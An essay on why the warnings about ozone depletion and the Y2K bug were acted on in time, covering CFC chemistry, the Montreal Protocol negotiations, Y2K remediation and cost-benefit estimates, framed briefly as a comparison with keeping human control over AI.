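# Ozone Depletion and the Year 2000 Bug: Why Two Warnings Were Acted On in Time, and Whether the Same Conditions Hold for AI

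## The two warnings and what was done about them

The ozone layer is the part of the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy it. Governments responded in 1987 with the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit ozone-depleting chemicals that was later amended to phase them out. The Year 2000 (Y2K) bug was a fault in software that stored years as two digits and therefore read 2000 as 1900. Programmers pointed it out from the 1970s onward, and in the later 1990s companies and governments around the world searched their computers for it and repaired what they found.

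Experts forecast serious technical harm from both ozone depletion and the Year 2000 bug, and institutions acted before the worst could happen. That is uncommon, which makes the two cases worth comparing with the current worry about whether people will keep control of artificial intelligence. AI control here means people's continuing ability to direct, limit, correct and stop AI systems, not the narrower research programme of the same name. Loeb (2026), who raises a different concern in *New Initials, Old Issues*, argues that anyone who remembers Y2K should think less about doomsday and more about how AI is quietly becoming part of banking, telecommunications and the oil and gas industry. The two concerns overlap in one respect, since a system that banks and power companies rely on is hard to stop.

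### How CFCs destroy ozone

The atmosphere contains very little ozone. According to *20 Questions and Answers*, the UN Environment Programme's plain-language companion to the 2022 scientific assessment, even the densest part of the ozone layer holds only a few thousand ozone molecules for every billion molecules of air. If all the ozone in the atmosphere lay at ground level as a pure gas, it would form a sheet about three millimetres thick. That small amount stops all of the most energetic ultraviolet light (UV-C) and most of the next band (UV-B). A thinner layer lets through more UV-B, which raises the risk of skin cancer and cataracts, weakens the immune system and harms crops and aquatic life.

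Sunlight continually makes ozone, and other reactions continually destroy it. Ultraviolet light splits an ordinary oxygen molecule, O₂, into two atoms, and each atom joins another oxygen molecule to form ozone, O₃. The amount of ozone depends on the balance between production and destruction, so a new chemical that speeds up destruction reduces the amount of ozone even though sunlight keeps making it at the same rate.

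CFCs looked like an unlikely candidate for this. As Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, recount, chemists developed them in the 1920s to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable, and their great merit was that they reacted with almost nothing. But a gas that reacts with almost nothing also has no easy way out of the air. CFCs barely dissolve in rain or seawater, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere is too weak to break them. So they accumulate, and winds slowly carry them upward. In the stratosphere they meet much harder ultraviolet light, which splits the molecule and frees a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

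Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first, the chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, which leaves ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygens pair up, and the chlorine is free again. Add the two lines together and the chlorine cancels out:

O₃ + O → 2 O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone as a catalyst, which means the reaction does not use it up and the same atom can destroy more ozone. Eventually the atom reacts with another gas to form a compound such as hydrogen chloride, which does not attack ozone, but further reactions can release the chlorine again. According to UNEP, one chlorine atom destroys many thousands of ozone molecules before the air that carries it sinks back to the lower atmosphere and rain washes it out. This is why a modest quantity of spray-can propellant could affect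 a layer that surrounds the planet.

Chlorine destroys ozone differently over the poles, where loose oxygen atoms are too scarce at the end of winter for the usual cycle to run quickly. The extreme cold of the Antarctic winter forms thin clouds in the stratosphere, and on the surfaces of the cloud particles, large amounts of harmless chlorine compounds turn back into reactive ones. When the sun returns, chlorine monoxide reacts with itself rather than with oxygen atoms, and the loss can reach 2 to 3 percent of the ozone per day. Molina and Rowland had included only reactions between gases in their calculations, and had remarked that almost nothing was known about reactions on particles. Those reactions led to the ozone hole, the severe seasonal loss over Antarctica that British scientists reported in 1985. The two chemists had identified the right cause, but the forecasts of the time, as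 Willi and colleagues note, put the first noticeable loss in the middle of the twenty-first century, decades later than it occurred over Antarctica.

### Why the damage outlasts the emissions

A gas's atmospheric lifetime is the time in which about 63 percent of a given release disappears. UNEP gives about 50 years for CFC-11 and about 100 for CFC-12, the two most abundant CFCs. If the gas decays at a steady rate, the share left after *t* years is e^(−*t*/τ), where τ is the lifetime. At that rate, e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent, of the CFC-12 released by a hair spray in 1975 was still in the air in 2025.

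Old equipment adds to the delay, because refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam keep leaking CFCs for years after production stops. Developed countries ended nearly all CFC production in 1996, yet the amount of CFC-12 in the air kept rising until 2002, and in 2020 it was still only 2.8 percent below its 1993 level. UNEP expects the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere to return to its 1980 level in about 2066. Stopping all remaining emissions at the start of 2023 would have moved that date only about a decade earlier.

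Waiting for clear damage from CFCs before acting commits the world to decades more damage. Molina and Rowland pointed out in 1974 that if measurements ever showed an effect on ozone, the effect would keep getting worse for some time, and recovery would be slow even if emissions fell.

### Ozone from 1974 to 1990

The warning appeared in June 1974 and met with little reaction from the public or from governments. Later that year Molina and Rowland presented their findings alongside a meeting of the American Chemical Society and called for a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorant and hair spray. Spray cans were a natural target because few people would have called hair spray a necessity, and propellants made up more than half of American CFC consumption in the mid-1970s, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1993). The aerosol industry fought back. According to a newspaper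 account repeated in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents.

Some firms and local governments acted before the federal government did. In June 1975, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest American maker of aerosols, announced that it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays. In July 1975 the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected a case brought by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, because it found the evidence too weak. In September 1976 a National Academy of Sciences report confirmed the Molina and Rowland hypothesis but advised the government to postpone regulation. Two federal agencies proposed a phase-out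 the next month anyway.

On 17 March 1978 the EPA, the CPSC and the Food and Drug Administration together banned CFC propellants in all but "essential" products. The CPSC had estimated that such a rule would affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion spray cans sold in the United States each year. The EPA later said that the ban cut the use of CFCs in American aerosols by about 95 percent and so removed nearly half of national consumption. This gives the rule a little too much credit, because releases from aerosols had already fallen by about two-fifths before the rule existed, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

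Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands passed bans too, but most of Europe did not. Willi and colleagues write that over the following decade, new uses of CFCs and growth in existing uses cancelled the gain from the bans.

The international response took longer still. In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, in which they promised to share research and work toward later rules. It mentioned CFCs only in an annex. The report of the ozone hole came out two months later. On 16 September 1987 the first signatories signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their CFC production and consumption by 1998. Andersen and colleagues count 24 countries and the European Commission as first signatories, though other accounts differ by a country or two. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to phase out the most damaging chemicals by 2000 in developed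 countries and by 2010 in developing ones. In Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries up to 1996.

### The two-digit year

A program that calculates a person's age subtracts the year of birth from the current year. If it stores only the last two digits of each year, then in 1999 it correctly calculates the age of someone born in 1960 as 99 minus 60, or 39. In 2000 it calculates 00 minus 60 and gives the person's age as minus 60.

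What happens next depends on the program. It may carry on, because it uses the number for nothing important. It may write the wrong number into a database, where other programs will read it. Or it may stop altogether. Loeb argues that hardly anyone could tell in advance which of these a particular system would do, and much of the later quarrel about whether the repair was worth its cost stems from that uncertainty.

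Comparing two dates goes wrong in the same way as subtracting them. Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte Consulting's international Y2K teams, told Columbia Engineering about a British grocer (Marks & Spencer, he thought) that took delivery of some tinned meat in the late 1980s. The use-by date was 01/00. The software read this as January 1900 and rejected the tins as more than 80 years out of date. When the shop reordered, it rejected the replacements too. Thomas was recalling this decades later, so some details may be wrong, but the mechanism is the ordinary Y2K fault. Any program that handled dates far enough ahead would run into it before 2000.

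The habit of dropping the "19" from years was older than computers. The most popular punched card had 80 columns, each holding about one character, so people saved space where they could, and many early computer files were copies of the cards. Memory was expensive in the 1960s, which gave programmers another reason to continue. A US federal standard of 1968 and an American national standard of 1971 then made the practice official by letting users write the year with two digits. Both attached qualifications, and the 1968 standard allowed four digits where data spanned more than one century. By the time memory became cheap, two digits were the norm.

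Any system that calculated over time depended on dates, including nearly all of those in finance. *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998), testimony from the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, listed the parts of the economy at risk: banking, telecommunications, utilities, transport, health and emergency services, manufacturing, small business, and state and local government. People who worked on the repair disagreed about how far the fault extended into machinery. William Pinson, who ran the upgrade effort at a supplier to the oil and gas industry, recalled clock chips that counted years in two digits and had to be replaced even when the software was correct. David Jeffries, a vice president at IBM, remembered mainly problems with application software, and both men were probably right about their own customers.

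### Y2K from 1971 to 2000

Robert Bemer published the first warning in 1971, in a computer company's journal, where he urged "extreme caution" with two-digit years. In 1979 he wrote more directly that programs might fail in 2000. Peter de Jager, a computer operator for IBM in Canada, noticed the problem in 1978 and took it to his boss, who told him to relax because it was 22 years away and somebody would have fixed it by then. Many managers must have expected to replace their systems well before 2000, and those who did had no obvious reason to spend money on the problem in 1978.

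De Jager remembers that by 1989 still nobody was working on the Year 2000 bug. He got a small preview of it on 1 January 1990, when an IBM office system that stored the year as a single digit failed as the 9 turned to 0. In 1993 he wrote an article for the trade magazine *Computerworld*, which the editors titled "Doomsday 2000", and he spent the rest of the decade campaigning. Jeffries first noticed colleagues with Y2K in their job titles in about 1995. The US House of Representatives held its first hearing on the subject in 1996.

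Early in 1998 President Clinton set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, chaired by John Koskinen, to coordinate government and industry work. In March, about 21 months before the deadline, the GAO told Congress that many federal agencies were behind schedule and, at their current pace, would not fix all their most important systems in time. Staff of the U.S. Senate Y2K committee found that companies were disclosing disappointingly little to investors, and that some left Y2K out entirely because they did not consider it a material threat.

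Much of the visible effort was made in those months. By November 1999, the Clinton administration claimed to have fixed 99 percent of the federal government's mission-critical systems (Dorobek, 1999, *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says*). Koskinen told the House the same month that he expected the power grids, telephone networks, financial systems and main transport systems to keep working, though "not every system will be fixed" (International Information Programs, 1999, *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*). Outside the United States, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) worked to limit the damage under UN auspices and with World Bank money. De Jager later estimated the total cost at $300 billion to $400 billion, while admitting that an exact figure is impossible to get.

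The council's staff monitored events around the clock from 30 December to 3 January. They stayed until the end of March to watch for leap-day problems, and then left (Nextgov, *President's Y2K council disbands*, 2000). The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem subtitled its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), "Crisis Averted". The quiet New Year alone was not enough to establish whether there had been a crisis to avert.

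### Timeliness and the four conditions

For this comparison, a response to a warning is timely if it comes before the worst of the forecast harm. Both responses meet this fairly generous standard. The standard allows for some harm before the response, as happened with ozone. Instruments in Antarctica had recorded an ozone loss of about 20 percent in 1981, six years before countries signed the Montreal Protocol. The standard also allows for a wrong forecast, so a timely response can turn out to have been unnecessary, as critics believe the Y2K repair was.

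The responses to both warnings came in time, but they were slow, and most of those who could have acted early did little for years. The American aerosol ban came four years after the Molina and Rowland paper, the Montreal Protocol after 13, and the London agreement among governments to end CFC production after 16. With Y2K the gap was longer, about 25 years from Bemer's first article to the first House hearing.

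Waiting did more harm in the case of ozone. A two-digit year did little harm until a program had to handle a date in 2000, so a repair in 1998 protected a system about as well as the same repair in 1978 would have, though it probably cost more because there was more old software to search. Every year of CFC emissions added gas that would stay in the atmosphere for a lifetime or longer. Willi and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the world had begun replacing CFCs in 1975 with chemicals and methods already available, and found less ozone loss, a smaller ozone hole and an earlier recovery. They reasonably do not blame the governments of the time, which had disputed science, no credible estimate of the cost and a forecast that noticeable loss was some 75 years away.

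Four features of a problem, the enabling conditions, may make people more likely to act on a warning, and AI control can be checked against them. Substitutes are cheap when another chemical, process or product does the same job without the harm and costs little more. Responsibility is concentrated when a few firms or governments could solve most of the problem by their own decisions. A deadline is visible when everyone concerned can see the date by which they must finish and nobody can plausibly argue for a later one. Losers are few when hardly anyone with the power to block the remedy would be much worse off under it.

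All four held to different degrees in the two cases. Y2K had an unmistakable deadline, but the faulty code was spread across nearly every organisation that ran old software. A handful of chemical companies and industrial countries made most of the world's CFCs, but ozone depletion had no fixed deadline.

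## The case that science and diplomacy moved governments on ozone

Without a fixed deadline, governments could keep postponing action on CFCs, and most did for more than a decade. A common explanation for why they finally acted is that scientists identified the danger, agreed about it and convinced governments, and that good diplomacy then led to an agreement. In the simplest version, the ozone hole frightened the public and leaders responded. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a policy brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, gives roughly this account and describes the world as "struck with fear" in 1985. The best-known defenders of the scientific explanation make a more careful claim that fits the dates better.

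### What Benedick, Haas and Parson claim

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, told a US Senate committee that science was "the indispensable element" in the treaty's success (*The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, 2005). The science was still uncertain when negotiations began in late 1986. The argument for controls depended on computer models whose predictions changed, sometimes contradicting earlier ones, each time scientists refined them. Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emission levels. The few ground-level measurements of UV-B even showed it falling. In Benedick's view, scientists revealed a danger that nobody would otherwise have noticed in time, then left their laboratories to help officials compare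 the risks of acting with the risks of waiting.

Benedick also thought that governments could not agree until scientists from different countries did. The twelve-member European Community was the main opponent of controls. He says it based its position largely on data from a few chemical companies, including ICI, Atochem and Hoechst, and that his team once came across an official Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. He told his own delegation never to exaggerate the evidence, because opponents could use any exaggeration against them. This caution may have helped in 1987, when officials inside the Reagan administration tried to reverse the American position and, by his account, suggested that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. Congress, scientists and the press ridiculed the idea, and Reagan personally decided in favour of strong controls.

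Benedick was crediting a method he had used himself, and by 2005 he ran an organisation that promotes science in environmental policy. His account of how weak the evidence was in 1986 is easier to trust than his praise of the scientists, because admitting that weakness makes his argument harder to defend.

Peter Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, explained how a small number of experts could have had so much influence. He drew on more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters. He concluded that an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and a view of what to do about it, had pushed for regulation. This one included atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in several countries. They collected information, passed it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped them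 form their policies, sometimes by persuading individuals and sometimes by taking over the channels through which decisions passed. Haas argued that their most important success was with the US government and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, because when those two changed course, they changed the choice facing every other government and firm. His explanation requires only that a few well-placed people believed the scientists, and it could hold even if the public hardly noticed.

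Most governments did little for years after the Molina and Rowland paper. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson argues that official assessments changed what governments and firms did when the findings alone had not, however well known and well verified. In an assessment, a large group of scientists reviews all the research on a question and reports what it supports as a whole. Assessments probably had more effect because a government can respond to a single paper by citing another or waiting for next year's, but it is much harder to dismiss a report that its own experts helped to write.

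### Finding the ozone hole

British scientists had measured ozone in Antarctica since the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*, spring values at two of their stations, Halley and Faraday, had fallen steadily since the mid-1970s. Ozone overhead is measured in Dobson units, and 100 units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick. The spring value in Antarctica was about 300 units in the 1950s, according to NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and the atmosphere. By October 1984 the value at Halley was below 200.

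*Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica in *Nature*. Benedick puts the loss at about 40 percent compared with the 1960s, and says that the group at first hesitated to publish because the figures looked too fantastic. Japanese scientists also published early reports of low values, but the loss became widely known through the British paper, which suggested CFCs as the cause.

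Farman and his colleagues also explained why forecasters had missed the loss. Most forecasts came from one-dimensional models, which treat the atmosphere as a single column of air and calculate how its chemistry changes with height. Modellers had set the column at 30 degrees north, about the latitude of Cairo, and others often took the result as an estimate for the whole planet. A column at that latitude has no polar winter, so the models suggested that total ozone would change little for at least another decade, when it had already fallen by more than a third over Antarctica.

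The models also left out the reactions on cloud particles that cause most of the Antarctic loss. The British team correctly pointed to extreme cold and rising chlorine, but proposed a different chemical mechanism, involving the balance between two nitrogen oxides. Their paper established the loss but left its cause open. Earlier measurements could not have given much warning either, because extending their trend in a straight line would have forecast nothing unusual. Benedick told the senators that chlorine over Antarctica had risen for decades from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion, with no visible effect on ozone until it passed about two parts per billion.

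Satellites were measuring ozone over Antarctica the whole time. Their software flagged any value under 180 units as suspect, because before 1983 nobody had seen one below 200 and the sensor's calibration did not extend that low. The flagged readings survived, though Benedick repeats a well-known story that the computers automatically threw them away. RealClimate, a website run by climate scientists, calls that story "mostly true, but not quite". Scientists soon used the readings to show that the loss covered a large region around the South Pole.

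The discovery was politically awkward for Britain, which opposed strict controls. Benedick claims that in 1985 the British government stopped paying for the Antarctic mission that had found the hole, for "obvious political motives". He says the American chemical industry's trade association paid for it instead because it wanted an answer either way. He was negotiating against Britain at the time, so his reading of the motive deserves some caution.

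### The assessments and the Antarctic expedition

The largest assessment before the treaty was *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. About 150 scientists of various nationalities worked on it for more than a year and produced three volumes totaling nearly 1,100 pages. NASA and NOAA led the work with the World Meteorological Organization, UNEP, the German research ministry and the Commission of the European Communities. The Commission's involvement mattered most for the negotiations, because European delegates could not easily dismiss a report it had helped to produce as American propaganda, though they could still argue that controls were too expensive.

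The assessment did not settle how large the danger was, partly because the models projected ozone a century ahead and their results depended heavily on how many CFCs people would buy in the meantime. Experts who agreed on the chemistry could therefore still disagree widely about the danger. Haas notes that the projected harm to health was 90 percent greater if emissions grew by 2.5 percent a year than if they grew by 1.2 percent. Over a hundred years, the lower rate multiplies annual emissions by a little over three and the higher rate by nearly twelve.

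In 1987 UNEP held a scientific meeting to compare what different models projected under the same control strategies. Such a comparison separates disputes about chemistry from disputes about future sales, and makes it harder for a delegation to choose whichever model it prefers.

While negotiators were finishing the text in Montreal that September, scientists were in Antarctica with balloons, a DC-8 airliner fitted as a laboratory and a converted U-2 spy plane that could fly into the stratosphere. Their preliminary results, released about two weeks after the signing, showed high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal loss of ozone so far. In October the Harvard chemist Michael McElroy told the Senate that there was "no longer reason to doubt" that industrial gases containing chlorine were largely responsible.

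In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported on its re-examination of all the earlier measurements from the ground and the air. It found that ozone had declined between 1969 and 1986, by what Benedick calls "small but significant amounts", over the populated regions of the northern hemisphere, including North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. This decline was separate from the Antarctic ozone hole, and the models behind the treaty had underestimated both losses.

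The new findings made the treaty look inadequate within months of its signing. The atmosphere contained about three parts per billion of chlorine, and rising. Scientists now believed that holding chlorine steady would make the Antarctic ozone loss permanent, and that the ozone there would recover only if chlorine fell to about two parts per billion. Halving production of the gases that supplied the chlorine could not bring it down that far, because they stay in the atmosphere for so long.

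### How well the dates fit

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved the cause of ozone depletion, so that proof cannot explain why they signed. NOAA's chronology of scientific assessments and policy decisions shows no assessment between the 1985 report and the treaty. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, a chapter of Parson's book (2003), describes two disturbing claims from 1985, one of extreme seasonal ozone loss in Antarctica and one of large losses worldwide. Scientists did not resolve either claim until the year after the Protocol.

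What governments did next does fit the view that scientific proof moved them. Parson links the resolution of those claims to spreading calls to eliminate CFCs, and press reports that Haas cites support his account. The head of the EPA asked for a total ban in September 1988. In March 1989 the twelve European Community countries, which had led the resistance two years earlier, decided to ban the chemicals too. The London agreement followed in 1990. Substitutes were also improving in those years, so science may not have caused all of this by itself, but the evidence for its influence is better for 1990 than for 1987.

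The early 1980s are harder to explain if governments simply followed the science. Ravishankara, Newman and colleagues recall that a 1981 international assessment had forecast a loss of up to about 15 percent of the ozone layer by the middle of the twenty-first century. In 1982, a US National Academy of Sciences report suggested that the threat was smaller than scientists had thought. Interest in regulation fell to some extent, as expected, and two members of Congress tried to limit the EPA's ozone work to research. But they failed, and by 1987 the United States was pressing other countries for strong controls.

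Pielke and Betsill (1997), in *Policy for science for policy*, think an American law explains this. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 so that the head of the EPA had to regulate any substance whose effect on the stratosphere, in his judgment, "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Regulators could therefore act on a reasonable expectation of harm, without proving that CFCs had harmed anyone or even that ozone had declined. The wording dated back to a 1975 bill, a year after the Molina and Rowland paper.

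Benedick describes the provision as permission to regulate, while Pielke and Betsill read it as a duty. In October 1980 the EPA acknowledged the danger and called for a freeze on CFC production. Reagan was elected a month later, and his first EPA chief, Anne Gorsuch, had little enthusiasm for further rules. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued the agency in 1984, with some hope of success because a court can enforce a duty more easily than a permission. Pielke and Betsill argue that the lawsuit and its settlement pushed the EPA and the United States back into active work on ozone.

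The EPA still needed scientific grounds for expecting harm, but the law reduced the evidence it needed before it had to act. This helps explain why the United States and the European Community read the same research and took opposite positions, a difference that science alone cannot account for.

### The objections of Grundmann and Pielke

The sociologist Reiner Grundmann rejects what he calls the linear model, the belief that knowledge flows naturally into policy. In *Ozone and climate governance* (2018), he names Benedick and Haas among those who credit the treaty to scientists speaking "with one voice". He replies that the most important report on long-term depletion, from the Ozone Trends Panel, came out a year too late, and that even the panel's members agreed only that ozone was declining, not on the causes. Benedick, however, told the Senate that by then the evidence implicated CFCs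 "beyond dispute". The two men may be talking about different things, since the expedition had tied chlorine to the Antarctic loss and the small decline elsewhere was harder to attribute.

Grundmann gives more weight to practical matters. American consumers had moved to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays, and American CFC producers complained that the spray-can ban gave their European rivals an unfair advantage and wanted the same rules for everyone. He also calls ozone depletion a "tame" problem, one with an identifiable solution and a clear test of success. These points explain well why the world could solve the problem, but less well why governments acted in 1987, because he says the choice between waiting and regulating had existed from the outset. The producers had lived with the aerosol ban since 1978, yet by his dating they began to reconsider their position only in 1986.

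Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, disputes the popular account. He cites a US poll from December 1987 and January 1988, in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth of 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water. Fewer than half of the respondents expressed serious concern. By then the United States had signed the treaty, which it ratified a few months later. Newspapers had paid little attention either. Across ten leading papers in four countries between 1977 and 1985, the most stories any one paper ran in a year was about 20, in the *New York Times* in 1982. Pielke argues that politicians succeeded because they chose measures that made sense however the science turned out, and started with uses of CFCs for which alternatives already existed.

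The poll is strong evidence against the claim that the public was terrified. It also counts against Benedick's claim that educating the public had built support for the treaty, though he put more emphasis on scientists' influence on officials. It doesn't contradict Haas, who was writing about persuasion among experts, officials and companies. The newspaper count is less useful than it looks because it stops in 1985, the year the world learned of the ozone hole.

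### How an unexplained hole could break a stalemate

The best reply to Grundmann and Pielke is that the ozone hole could change the negotiations even without agreement on its cause. In March 1985 governments could not agree on any controls and settled for the Vienna Convention, but thirty months later they agreed to halve production. Peter Usher, a UNEP official, told Pielke and Betsill in 1996 that the years before Vienna had lacked the intensity and urgency of the years before Montreal. Grundmann concedes that the hole focused policymakers' attention, especially because it was completely unexpected.

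The surprise of the ozone hole probably mattered as much as the loss of ozone. Before 1985, a government that did not want controls could point out that the models were unreliable and propose waiting for better ones. The hole confirmed that the models were unreliable, but it also showed that they could miss a loss of 40 percent. Even an official who doubted that CFCs were to blame had to accept that ozone could collapse over a whole region without warning. Because CFCs stay in the air for so long, this uncertainty became a reason to act quickly.

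Assessments then limited what the reluctant governments could deny. *Governing the Invisible Commons*, by Epstein, Pérez and colleagues, summarises Parson as arguing that stalled talks began to progress again partly because the negotiators accepted the assessments as authoritative. Delegates kept arguing about costs and timetables, but they could compromise on these in a way they could not on whether chlorine destroys ozone.

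The diplomats also reduced how certain a government had to be before it could sign. They began with a framework convention that committed nobody to cuts. In an interview for *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, a retrospective from the Geneva science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, a commentator named Najam compares such a convention to an empty shell that later protocols fill. The Montreal Protocol itself required regular meetings to review and revise its terms, and independent expert panels reported to those meetings. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) credits this requirement, along with early American leadership, for much of what followed. The *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) describes the strategy as "start small and progressively strengthen". A government that doubted the science in 1987 could accept a modest cut, knowing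 it would have a say in anything stricter.

*How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) recommends the protocol's model of trusted science for other global environmental limits. Grundmann objects to loose talk of learning from Montreal because climate change, unlike ozone depletion, has no single solution. Both could be right, since trusted assessments can remove one obstacle to agreement, but a harder problem may have several others.

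How far science moved the companies remains doubtful. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users, accepted international controls in September 1986, three months before formal negotiations opened. Benedick attributes this to the growing scientific consensus, and the timing is consistent with his explanation, since the discovery of the ozone hole and the large assessment both came first. But the companies also had a commercial reason to want European competitors under the same rules, and American officials were weighing the costs and benefits of controls for their own reasons. We cannot tell from the dates whether the companies believed the scientists or saw an advantage, and both may well be true.

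## The case that costs and benefits moved governments on ozone

In May 1987, four months before the first governments signed the Montreal Protocol, American officials were comparing what controls on CFCs would cost with what they would save, and the savings were far larger. Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that American decisions largely determined the treaty's success, and that Americans supported it because it was a bargain for them. He took most of his figures from the economist Scott Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft*.

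Part of his evidence is that countries changed sides. The United States led the world on ozone and then rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. Britain resisted controls on CFCs and later pressed for controls on greenhouse gases. These reversals are hard to explain by saying that one country cared more about the environment or listened more to scientists. Americans expected to pay little and gain a lot from ozone controls, while prominent estimates showed them paying a lot and gaining little under Kyoto.

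### What the treaty was worth to the United States

The EPA estimated the costs and benefits to the United States alone, in 1985 dollars. Sunstein reports the estimates together with projections of how much of the ozone layer would disappear under each policy.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the US | none | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the US | none | $21 billion | $21 billion |
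| Benefit per dollar spent | none | about $65 | about $170 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

On these figures, acting alone paid. The United States would gain more than it spent even if no other country did anything.

The benefits came from a projection of more than five million American deaths from skin cancer and more than 25 million cases of cataract by 2165. Halving CFCs would reduce these to 200,000 deaths and two million cases. Many of these people had not been born in 1987, so the result depended on how much their lives counted in the calculation.

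Economists usually discount future benefits, counting a benefit for less the later it arrives. A benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of *B*/(1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the annual discount rate. A benefit of $1 million a century from now is worth about $138,000 today at a rate of 2 percent, and about $1,150 at 7 percent. The administration's economists chose a relatively low rate, which made the deaths far in the future count for much more.

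That choice was partly a moral one. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, writes that officials recognised this and adopted a principle of neutrality between generations. Under that principle, any reasonable comparison of costs and benefits overwhelmingly favoured regulation. Sunstein describes the United States as acting like a self-interested consumer, but concedes that the low rate can suggest some altruism toward future generations of Americans, though not of other countries.

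The president's Council of Economic Advisers also worked on the question. In *Ozone Background Paper*, dated 15 May 1987, the council's Moore (1987) asked officials to include a paragraph on costs and benefits in a briefing they were preparing. Using the EPA's risk assessment, he estimated that freezing CFCs and then cutting them by 20 percent would prevent about 992,900 skin cancer deaths among Americans already alive or born by 2075. A further cut of 30 percent would prevent another 78,700.

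About 93 percent of the lives saved would therefore come from the freeze and the first cut, which were easier to negotiate. The further cut still looked worthwhile. If a life is worth even $1 million, 78,700 lives are worth about $79 billion before discounting, nearly four times what the EPA estimated the whole treaty would cost the country.

Moore called the resulting benefit a lower bound, presumably because he counted only deaths. But he also assumed that people would not change their behaviour, when some would surely have spent less time in stronger sunlight. His total is about a fifth of the five million deaths that Sunstein cites, so the estimates were far from precise.

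A rough worldwide estimate, which Sunstein adapts from a 1997 Canadian study, shows a much lower return. It covers only the years to 2060 and credits the treaty with preventing 333,500 deaths from skin cancer and 129 million cases of cataract. The benefits come to about $1,130 billion and the costs to $235 billion, or a little under $5 gained for each dollar spent, compared with $170 in the American estimate. Given that gap, the American ratio can't be treated as a measurement, but the treaty's benefits exceed its costs on either estimate.

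The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American advocacy group that opposes much regulation, accuses the EPA in *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk* of grossly overstating the benefits of its ozone rules. The agency had put those benefits at between $8 trillion and $32 trillion. The institute complains that nobody has measured the predicted long-term rise in UV-B, but this is weak evidence against the rules, because their purpose was to prevent that rise. The early estimates of ozone loss also proved too low in at least one respect. The Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Loss Figures Sharply Raised; 200,000 More Deaths Likely* reports an announcement by the head of the EPA that the ozone layer over the United States had thinned by 4 to 5 percent in twelve years. Earlier studies had found 1 to 3 percent.

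The EPA's cost estimate may also have been too low. Lieberman's *The High Cost of Cool* estimated that ending American CFC production by the end of 1995 would cost $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade for refrigeration and air conditioning alone, or $445 to $994 per household. That estimate was for a complete phase-out on a short deadline, while the EPA's $21 billion was for the milder 1987 treaty. But even Lieberman's highest figure is about 7 percent of the benefit the EPA expected if the United States acted alone, so the country would still have come out ahead if the EPA had overstated that benefit tenfold.

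### Why acting alone could not save the ozone layer

Economists often treat pollution that crosses borders as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Jehn, in an online essay on the Montreal Protocol, describes CFCs in roughly this way, with every country preferring to continue production while the others stopped. Sunstein thinks this is wrong about the United States and several other important countries. If a country gains $65 for each dollar it spends on its own cuts, it has no reason to wait for others.

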